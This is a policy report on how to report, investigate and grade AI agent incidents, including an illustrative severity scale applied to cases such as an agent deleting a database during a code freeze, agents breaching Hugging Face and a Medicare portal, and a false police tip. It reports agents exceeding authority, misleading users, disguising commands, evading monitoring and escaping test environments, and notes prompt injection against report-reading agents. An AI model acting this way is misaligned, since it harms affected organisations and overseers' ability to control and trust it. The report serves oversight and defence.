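| Evidence | Whether the logs are safe, and who holds them | Relevant extracts, and a list of gaps |
| Cause | A suspicion, or "unknown" | System, contextual, cognitive and organisational causes |

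Suppose a firm discovers on Tuesday that its agent sent €40,000 to the wrong supplier on Monday. By Tuesday evening, the firm could report the product, the amount, the time of the payment and that it had suspended the agent. It might not know whether the bank can recover the money, or which model the vendor was using on Monday. Marking those answers "unknown" is better than delaying the report or guessing.

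Reporters also differ in what they can know on the first day. Hugging Face could describe the damage to its systems but not the model responsible. The form must therefore accept a report that names no AI system, as long as the reporter has a reason to suspect that one was involved.

The separate end dates fix a gap in the template, which has a field only for when the system returned to normal. In the Medicare case, the flaw remained long after the model had stopped using it. The template's timeline also has no field for when the victims learned of the incident.

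The proposals differ on whether reports should include free text. Pustozerova and colleagues want standardised reports to use broad categories instead of narrative, because a detailed account can identify people even without naming them. But a new kind of failure will not fit the existing categories, and the first few reports of it may be the most valuable. The confidential report could include the narrative, with only the categories made public.

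### Which logs to keep, and for how long

An incident report depends on evidence saved before anyone knew it would matter. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and the agent's other components, along with times, versions and session identifiers. They should also record the state of each tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

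In 2025, Anthropic by default kept the text of customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days is too short for incidents that are discovered only when somebody searches old records. The Medicare breach, the false tip and the first visa application may have gone unnoticed for longer than that. Those agents ran inside the companies, which may keep their own logs longer than their customers' data, but a fault in a customer's agent could go unnoticed for just as long.

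The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have been long enough in all three cases, but it does not say that the logs must include tool calls, memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory so gradually that six months pass before anyone recognises the attack.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep full logs for six months and a reduced record for perhaps two years. The reduced record would hold times, versions, permissions and tool names, but not the text of conversations. Agents that handle money or log into people's accounts could have longer retention periods, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. As soon as anyone suspects an incident, the company should suspend automatic deletion of everything related to it.

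Keeping full logs still conflicts with privacy. They may contain medical questions, passwords or a company's unreleased plans, and people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Some customers have "zero retention" agreements, under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose strict limits on who can get such an agreement. It may be better for a hospital to keep the log on its own computers and release the relevant part after an incident. This would preserve the evidence without the developer holding every patient's conversations.

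Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone could attack a company to make it disclose confidential information in the resulting report. Keeping the stored evidence separate from the report removes most of that incentive. Investigators could inspect the developer's instructions or code on its premises, and the report would state only the fault they found.

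Agents may also tamper with logs, so companies should store logs where the agent has no write access. Some agents in the Hugging Face breach disguised their commands, which is a reason to record what the computer executed as well as what the agent wrote.

### One incident, several reporters

OpenAI identified the models involved as its own five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). During those five days, a central office would have had a report from the victim that didn't name the developer. Modal, the cloud company, and its customer could each have supplied another account of the incident.

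Reports of the same incident from different sources often complement each other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a study of aircraft striking wildlife in the United States. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the main database and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. Deleting the duplicates would have lost those additions.

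Sidhu and colleagues propose a number that links successive reports from the same reporter. A second number should identify the incident, so that the developer, the deployer and the victim can each file their own series of reports under it. Agent identifiers would also help connect these reports. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the US think tank IAPS, recommends persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that interact with critical infrastructure. A victim could then quote the agent's identifier in a report. But a criminal could remove the identifier, so an agent may have been involved even if no identifier is found.

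The proposals say little about when to merge reports. These rules would cover most of the difficulties in the 2026 cases:

- Link reports if they share a technical detail, such as an agent identifier, a stolen password or a network address, and their times overlap. Similar harm is not enough.
- Keep every original report and show who supplied each fact.
- If two accounts conflict, display both until evidence settles the matter.
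- Count each loss once, but list every victim.
- Let any reporter challenge a merger, and make it possible to undo.

For example, if the firm and its bank both report the misdirected €40,000, the fourth rule prevents it from being counted twice, as €80,000. The third rule would have been useful if Services Australia had found signs of stolen credentials while OpenAI's first notice still denied that any had been stolen.

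### Who should receive a report

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries and identified seven design choices: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, the kinds of incident covered, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The system's purpose affects most of the other choices. Learning from mistakes requires people to volunteer embarrassing facts, but a system for holding companies responsible may use those facts to punish them. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both aims.

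They also found that regulators usually handle compulsory reports, while agencies without enforcement powers are better suited to running voluntary systems, as NASA does for aviation. A regulator may prefer not to hear about failures that make its own supervision look weak.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In Dixon and Frase's version, companies would complete the full form, with some fields optional in voluntary reports, and members of the public would complete a short form covering the event, the AI system and the circumstances. This arrangement suits agent incidents because a person may know nothing about the model behind an agent that emptied their account.

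Several systems can easily become a maze. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a better model, because it takes reports of many kinds of emergency and forwards them to the right agencies. A similar office for agents could accept one form and divide the work:

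| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organisations | What the agent reached, and how | Change passwords, close the weakness |
| Developer and agent vendor | Versions, logs and tool details | Find related cases, repair the fault |
| Regulator | Facts that meet a legal duty | Demand answers, impose penalties |
| Learning body without enforcement powers | Near misses and confidential accounts | Find patterns, issue warnings |
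| Public | A summary without sensitive details | Judge whether the response was adequate |

The affected organisations should receive the report first, directly from the developer if possible, because they may be able to stop further harm that day. The office would also have to tell reporters in advance which facts it will pass to the regulator. If it passed on everything, people would soon stop reporting voluntarily.

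Many reports will go first to a company rather than a government agency. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A firm that sells an agent built on somebody else's model is in the retailer's position. It should be obliged, at least by contract, to pass serious reports to the model's developer.

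Developers also need to warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear. IAPS proposes a wider exchange that would include cloud providers. They might have noticed different signs of the Hugging Face attack, since it passed through a sandbox at Modal.

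### Who should investigate

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to an agent.
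5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would probably make the most difference in cases like those of 2026, most of which began in a developer's own training or testing. None of the seven recommendations, as listed, mentions notifying victims, which is a significant omission after the Medicare breach.

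The third would fill a gap left by voluntary investigations such as METR's, which did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency like aviation's NTSB. To investigate agents, it would need the power to demand logs, set its own scope and publish without the developer's approval. It would also need access to the model version and settings that were in use during the incident, to rerun the events.

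Finding qualified staff may be harder than passing the law. Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the necessary expertise, and many people who have it work for the companies under investigation or depend on them. An agency could still bring in outside specialists case by case, as long as it published their financial ties.

Agents' own accounts of incidents are unreliable. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, gives models incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Replit's agent told its user that he could not restore his data when he could. Nobody has shown that it was trying to deceive him, but investigators should check an agent's explanation against independent records whether or not they suspect deception.

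### Agents that run on open models

The proposals for frontier developers assume that the developer can see what its model does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no logs. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, and that autonomy, tool use and setting indicate an agent's risk better than the computing power used to train its model.

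University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. These cases show what open models can do but not how often they cause harm. A reporting system can't measure how often that happens if it excludes open models.

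The duty to report could fall on businesses whose agents can move large sums, change critical systems or act on many people's accounts, whichever model they use. Requiring reports from every hobbyist would make little sense. A criminal who releases a worm will not report it, so those reports would have to come from victims and cloud companies.

### Burden and legal exposure

More reporting means more work, especially if it includes near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the same ratio held for agents, a country with 100 harmful incidents a year could receive up to 30,000 reports of near misses, and a small office could not read them all.

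That justifies limiting the duty, but not dropping it. A company could report individually only the near misses that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again, and send a quarterly count of the rest. Dixon and Frase would leave hazards, unsafe conditions that have not yet produced an event, to voluntary reporting. Much of the agent information is already in logs, so software could fill in the versions, times and tool calls. CSET also recommends exploring automated collection.

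Lawsuits are a more serious worry for companies. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured only stated intentions, but the fear is plausible.

Both GovAI and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggest safe harbours for companies that report incidents. The protection should be narrow, or a developer could report an expensive mistake mainly to avoid paying for it. The law might bar courts from using the report itself against the company, but keep the underlying logs available and preserve victims' right to compensation. Companies that hid an incident or gave false information would get no protection.

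Some evidence supports keeping penalties in other parts of the system. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. The firms may have improved their security because they knew they would have to admit failures.

### Attackers and unread reports

A detailed report could also teach attackers how to repeat an incident. Software security teams usually tell the affected parties first and publish the details after a fix. This should work for a faulty tool or an exposed password, but it works less well for a weakness in a model's behaviour, which may have no complete fix. In that case, the public summary could describe the kind of failure and the harm without giving the exact text that caused the failure.

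The reporting system would itself be a target. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit agents that file or analyse reports. For instance, a report about a prompt injection may contain the malicious instructions, and an agent that summarises the report could follow them. The office should store such text separately, and no agent that reads it should be able to send or change reports.

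Finally, reports may pile up without changing anything, as they did before the collision near Reagan airport, and this can stop people from reporting. The US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and Wei and Heim note that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. GovAI's call to check that developers fix their failures addresses part of this problem, but the receiving office needs deadlines too. It could be required to answer every reporter within 30 days, even if only to say that it has linked the report to three others and is still waiting for the developer's logs.

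## A severity scale for agent incidents, worked through

An office that receives thousands of agent incident reports needs a severity scale to decide which to read first. The table compares the existing systems that come closest to one.

| System | What it grades | Who grades | When | Near misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A software flaw | Usually the vendor | Once somebody finds the flaw | Not applicable | One score from 0 to 10, with the answers behind it |
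| AIVSS | A flaw in an AI agent | Any assessor | Once somebody finds the flaw | Not applicable | One score from 0 to 10 |
| US medical device reports | An event | Hospital, importer or manufacturer | Within days or weeks | Malfunctions likely to kill or seriously injure next time | A category, such as death or injury |
| European aviation scheme | An occurrence | Aviation authority | After the report arrives | Yes, and they can outrank accidents | One combined grade, such as X3 |
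| INES | A nuclear or radiation event | National officials | Provisionally, then after investigation | Yes, up to Level 3 | One level from 0 to 7 |
| US cyber incident score | A cyber incident | CISA, partly from the victim's answers | Within an hour of the report | Only through possible impact | One score from 0 to 100 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AI incident | A language model | After public reports | Some, by the harm done | 13 separate grades |

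A scale for agents needs to grade how far an agent went beyond its authority. None of these systems grades this, because their regulators were dealing with machines such as pumps and aircraft, which have no instructions to disobey.

### Why an average gives the wrong order

Suppose a scale grades each event from 1 to 5 on three criteria. One event gets 5, 1 and 1, and another gets 3, 3 and 2. The averages are 2.33 and 2.67, so the event with the worst harm ranks lower.

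The numbers are also only labels. If the designers renumbered the top level from 5 to 7 without changing its criteria, the first event would average 3 and rank higher, although neither event had changed.

Taking the highest grade avoids this problem but ignores harm spread across several categories. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, assessed ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. Two of them, a wave of deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, reached level 3 of 5 in several categories of harm but never level 4 in any, although regulators clearly treated the harm as severe. A scale that took the highest grade would give both the same grade as an event that reached level 3 in one category and did no other harm.

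A decision table can handle both cases because its designers choose the result for each combination of grades, and readers can see those choices.

### Parts to borrow

The closest published scale comes from Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*. It grades the worst action an agent took during a test attack:

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Tried something harmful, but a control blocked it |
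| L2 | Completed a reversible action that affected only its user |
| L3 | Completed an irreversible action that affected only its user |
| L4 | Affected another party or shared data |
| L5 | Gained access or gave it to somebody else |
| L6 | Completed a chain of increasingly severe actions |

In one test, a defence that removed the agent's email tool cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 0%. One run still reached L4 on the scale, because the agent had put the attacker's message in a calendar invitation instead.

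The scale suits such tests better than real incidents. It doesn't account for the size of an incident, so a blocked €40 payment and a blocked theft of patient records would both be L1. If graders applied it to incidents without an attacker, the false homicide tip would be L4 because it reached the police, while the deletion of the Replit database would be only L2 or L3.

On authority, METR has graded 44 agent incidents on two axes, overreach and deception. Each has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or shutdown. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent *knowingly* exceeded its scope. Graders often can't tell what an agent knew without its written reasoning, so a scale that outsiders can use should leave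 out "knowingly".

Other proposals contribute less. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pairs severity with persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt, which responders need to know but which matters less once an incident is over. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes four levels, from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages, which don't suit incidents such as a false tip or a stolen password.

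### The illustrative scale

The following scale is an illustration that nobody has tested or adopted. It has five grades, and higher numbers are worse.

| Grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm done** | None, apart from time spent checking | Loss of up to $1 million, minor injury, or limited loss or exposure of data | Loss of $1 million to $100 million, serious injury, wrongful arrest, a service down for over 24 hours, or an intruder with control of a live system or its passwords | Loss of $100 million to $1 billion, a death, or exposure of sensitive records on over 100,000 people | Loss of over $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths |
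| **Authority exceeded** | Stayed within its instructions and limits | Broke an implicit limit | Broke an explicit rule | Got past a security control or monitoring | Resisted people trying to investigate or stop it |
| **Harm prevented** | Nothing above harm 1 was likely | Harm 2 or worse was likely, but other safeguards stood behind the one that worked | Harm 2 was likely, and only the last safeguard or luck prevented it | Harm 3 or 4 was likely, and only the last safeguard or luck prevented it | Not used |
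| **Reversibility** | Nothing to undo, or undone within a day | Fully undone later | Partly permanent, or nobody can confirm the repair | Mostly permanent | Not used |
| **Spread** | Only the agent's user or operator | One outside person or organisation | Two to nine | Ten or more organisations, or over 100,000 people | Not used |

Most of the thresholds come from existing rules. The $1 million and $100 million thresholds follow the expert survey based on the MIT tracker's criteria, and the top harm level resembles California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The 24-hour and 100,000-person thresholds come from EU rules on computer failures at financial firms, as Gomez and colleagues describe them.

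Three rules settle common doubts:

- Grade harm at its worst point, before any repair. If the owner recovers deleted data, the reversibility grade shows it.
- Count prevented harm only if it would have been at a higher level than the harm done.
- Include the cost of repairs in the harm, but not the time somebody spends establishing that nothing happened.

Each set of grades also has a confidence mark. Confidence is low if the facts come from one party, medium if the developer and the affected party agree on the main facts, and high if someone independent has examined the logs.

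A grader then reads down the next table and stops at the first row that fits.

| Overall level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 5 | Harm 4 |
| 4 | Harm 3 |
| 3 | Harm 2 with reversibility or spread of at least 2; or authority 4; or prevented harm 3 |
| 2 | Any other harm 2; or authority 2 or 3; or prevented harm 2 |
| 1 | Harm 1, authority 1 or prevented harm 1 |
| 0 | Anything else |

An incident with harm rated below 3 cannot go above Level 3. The nuclear scale has a similar cap for near misses. Level 5 has no upper limit, so a report should state the deaths and losses alongside the level.

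If an agent acting within its authority misdirects a €40,000 payment, the incident is Level 1 if the money is lost and Level 0 if anyone stops the payment. For a €4 million payment that was stopped, the level depends on what stopped it. If a bank clerk caught it by chance, prevented harm and the overall level are both 2. If a spending limit blocked it while the clerk's check still lay ahead, both are 1.

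### Grades for the five test incidents

| Incident | Harm | Authority | Prevented | Reversibility | Spread | Confidence | Overall | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Medium | 2 | 2 |
| Hugging Face breach | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | High | 3 | 3 |
| Medicare portal | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Medium | 3 | 2–3 |
| Visa applications | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Medium | 1 | 1–2 |
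| False homicide tip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Medium | 1 | 0–2 |

**Replit.** The agent broke an explicit freeze, so authority is 2. Harm is 1 because the owner got the data back the same day. Prevented harm is 2 because the outage would have lasted much longer if he had not tried the rollback anyway. Another rater might give prevented harm a 0 because the application was still being built, but the authority grade would keep the incident at Level 2.

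**Hugging Face.** According to OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 production servers and fully controlled at least one machine, so harm is 2. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Reversibility is 2 because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copies remain. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* adds that the agents accessed four accounts on four other services, which brings the spread to at least five organisations.

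Raters could easily disagree about prevented harm. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those models could have harmed a great many people. OpenAI's monitoring would probably not have stopped this in time, since OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to sources cited in the headline of iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. But the agents seem to have wanted information about the test's scorer, so tampering was possible but not likely, and the grade is 0. A rater who chose 3 would still reach Level 3 overall.

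In the Medicare portal incident, the model got past access controls and retrieved credentials, which gives authority 3 and harm 2. The reversibility grade is less certain, because Services Australia can replace the credentials but the model also copied internal files. A rater who thought those files trivial could grade reversibility 1, which would lower the incident to Level 2. Prevented harm could be 3 if the credentials would also have opened patients' records, but only someone who has seen the system could determine that.

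**Visa applications.** The model broke an implicit limit when it left a practice form for the live government site. If Anthropic's instructions expressly restricted it to the practice copy, the authority score would be 2 and the incident would be Level 2. The scale doesn't account for repetition, so 20 applications get the same grade as one, and a report should give the count.

**False homicide tip.** This case has the widest range of plausible grades. A rater who thinks the model was following its instructions to invent tasks would choose authority 0, which leads to Level 0. One who thinks a false tip could well have led to a wrongful arrest would give prevented harm a 2, because only the spam label stopped it. The grade here is based on the assumptions that any operator implicitly forbids lying to the police and that a vague tip would probably have taken up a few hours of detectives' time.

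A scale designed around five incidents will fit those five, so a different case is a fairer check. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software packages, while pursuing a fictional target. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

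Harm and reversibility both score 2, which makes this incident Level 3. Authority is harder to score. A source quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic's agents were "doing exactly what human beings told them to do". If so, authority scores 0, but the overall level stays the same.

### Comparison with grading harm alone

The five incidents rank in the same order by overall level as by harm grade. Hugging Face and Medicare tie for first, Replit comes next, and the visa applications and the tip tie for last. Ranking these five therefore doesn't require the other four grades.

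The results differ more if an outcome-only scale counts only injuries and reported financial losses, because all five incidents would then score zero. For example, ORX, an association that collects data on operational losses at financial firms, lists the financial impact of the Hugging Face breach as "None reported" and describes the intrusion under non-financial impact. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) has an AI-generated classification of "hazard", on the grounds that there was no sign of realised harm.

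The other grades matter most when an agent behaves alarmingly but fails. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in its tests had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. In the most serious case, according to Fortune, an agent tried to insert malicious code. If such an agent harmed nobody, it would score zero on an outcome-only scale. On the illustrative scale, it would be at Level 2 for evading monitoring, or Level 3 if it was resisting an investigation.

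The opposite case is an agent that does serious harm while obeying the person in charge of it. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code had about 30 targets, according to the AI Incident Database. Its authority grade would be 0 because the hackers directed the attack, but the harm and spread would still put it at Level 3 or above.

### Testing agreement between raters

The plausible ranges above are guesses about how far careful raters would disagree. A test with independent raters would replace them with data.

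Weighted kappa is a suitable measure because it penalises a disagreement between Levels 1 and 3 more than one between Levels 1 and 2. Suppose two raters grade 20 incidents:

| | Second rater: Level 1 | Second rater: Level 2 | Second rater: Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: Level 1** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **First rater: Level 2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| **First rater: Level 3** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
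| **Total** | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The most common version squares the distance between grades, so a one-level disagreement costs 1 point and a two-level disagreement costs 4.

1. The raters disagree by one level six times and never by two, for an observed cost of 6.
2. To find the cost expected by chance, multiply the row total by the column total for each cell and divide by 20. For the cell where the first rater says 1 and the second says 3, this gives 10 × 4 / 20 = 2. Over the whole table, chance would produce 8.4 one-level disagreements and 4 two-level ones, for a cost of 8.4 + (4 × 4) = 24.4.
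3. Weighted kappa is 1 − 6 / 24.4, or about 0.75.

Suppose another pair also agrees on 14 of the 20 incidents and has the same totals, but two of the six disagreements are between Levels 1 and 3. The observed weighted disagreement is 4 + (2 × 4) = 12, and weighted kappa falls to 0.51. Ordinary kappa is 0.52 for both pairs, so it does not reflect the difference.

Squaring the distance treats the levels as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table along with the statistic. Many publish no statistic of this kind. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

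Published figures for agreement on severity ratings vary widely. The two experts who tested the MIT tracker's criteria reached a weighted kappa of 0.31. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, three language models graded 188 test runs, and their weighted kappa against a rule-based program was between 0.88 and 0.97.

The second result is limited because the models mostly had to tell harmless runs from L4 runs. Of the 188 runs, 94 were harmless and 79 were at L4. Only four were at L5 or L6, and all three models graded every L6 run as L4. No human raters took part. Still, the study gives some reason to expect raters to agree more about what an agent did than about how much harm it caused, because a log can show directly that an agent deleted or shared a file.

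Estimates of possible harm may be the hardest to agree on. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate an AI system's answers about mental health. On the severity of potential harm, they agreed about as often as they would have by chance (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.001). The disagreement was systematic, because the experts held different views about what an AI system should do in such conversations. Raters could have the same difficulty agreeing on the grade for prevented harm.

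*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a sound procedure for sorting incidents by cause. Two people labelled about a fifth of 156 incidents using a draft rulebook, and the rules were revised where they had disagreed. Five engineers then labelled the incidents using the revised rules. A second round of labels for 31 incidents matched the first about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

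A test of the severity scale could follow the same steps, with a few changes. It should use raters who did not help write the criteria, and enough incidents at each level that raters cannot usually be right by guessing "minor". It should also report agreement separately for each of the five grades. If raters agree on spread but not on prevented harm, the designers will know to rewrite the criteria for prevented harm.

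### Regrading after an investigation

Raters can all agree and still be wrong if the facts first reported were wrong. A rater who relied on OpenAI's mistaken first email about the Medicare portal would probably have chosen harm 1, which makes the incident Level 2. OpenAI later admitted that the model had retrieved credentials, which raises harm to 2 and the incident to Level 3.

New facts can also change one grade without changing the overall level. When OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described an intrusion into one company. The accounts on other services became known later and raised the spread from 1 to 2. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports a further breach, disclosed on 2 October. If graders treated this breach and the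 Medicare breach as one incident, the spread would rise to 2 and the overall level would stay at 3.

Graders should therefore date each set of grades and keep the old ones. They probably need to grade an incident only at the first report, at the final report, and after any later discovery that changes an answer. To test how reliable early grades are, they could grade old incidents twice, first with only the facts available on day one and then with the full file.

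### If companies grade their own incidents

A developer that grades its own agents' incidents has an obvious reason to grade them low, and it can also keep them secret. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. A severity scale can't help with incidents that stay secret, so a duty to report them is also needed.

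Grading of known incidents can be divided between the affected organisation, which is usually best placed to grade harm, and the developer, which has the logs needed to grade authority. Somebody independent should then check every incident that either of them puts at Level 3 or above, and a random sample of the rest. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings on Hugging Face. That is better than no check, but OpenAI chose the advisers itself.

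Regrading would also reveal whether a developer habitually grades incidents too low. If investigations raised one developer's first grades ten times and lowered them once, while its competitors' grades moved about equally in both directions, the developer would need to explain the difference.

### Comparing a leak with an injury

The harm row puts a serious injury, a wrongful arrest and a $1 million loss at the same level, although nothing in the data shows that they are equally severe. Mylius avoided such comparisons in the MIT tracker, but an office that has to decide which report to read first makes them anyway, and it is better to write them down where people can object.

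The people who write the criteria should not be the only ones to make these judgements. A panel that includes members of the public could compare pairs of incidents, much as experts compared flaws for CVSS version 4.0, and revise the harm row every few years. Some disagreements will remain because people value privacy and money differently, so reports should name the kind of harm next to the grade, as in "harm 2, stolen passwords". The illustration also leaves out psychological harm, which a working scale would need. Gomez and colleagues found that existing severity criteria describe it poorly.

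### One number for the public

Newspapers and ministers will want a single number, and the decision table gives one. That number should always come with the grades behind it, just as a CVSS score must come with its vector. The Hugging Face breach would be reported as "Level 3 (harm 2, authority 3, prevented 0, reversibility 2, spread 2, confidence high)".

Many people will quote only "Level 3", which could also describe an agent that harmed nobody but resisted being shut down. If tests showed that readers regularly confused the two kinds of incident, separate numbers for harm and control would be better.

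A public severity level could also make incident rates more informative. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. That is about one per 47,000 runs. If the next review found six incidents in the same number of runs, the rate would double. Most people would still call that an improvement if the first three were all Level 3 and the next six were all Level 1.
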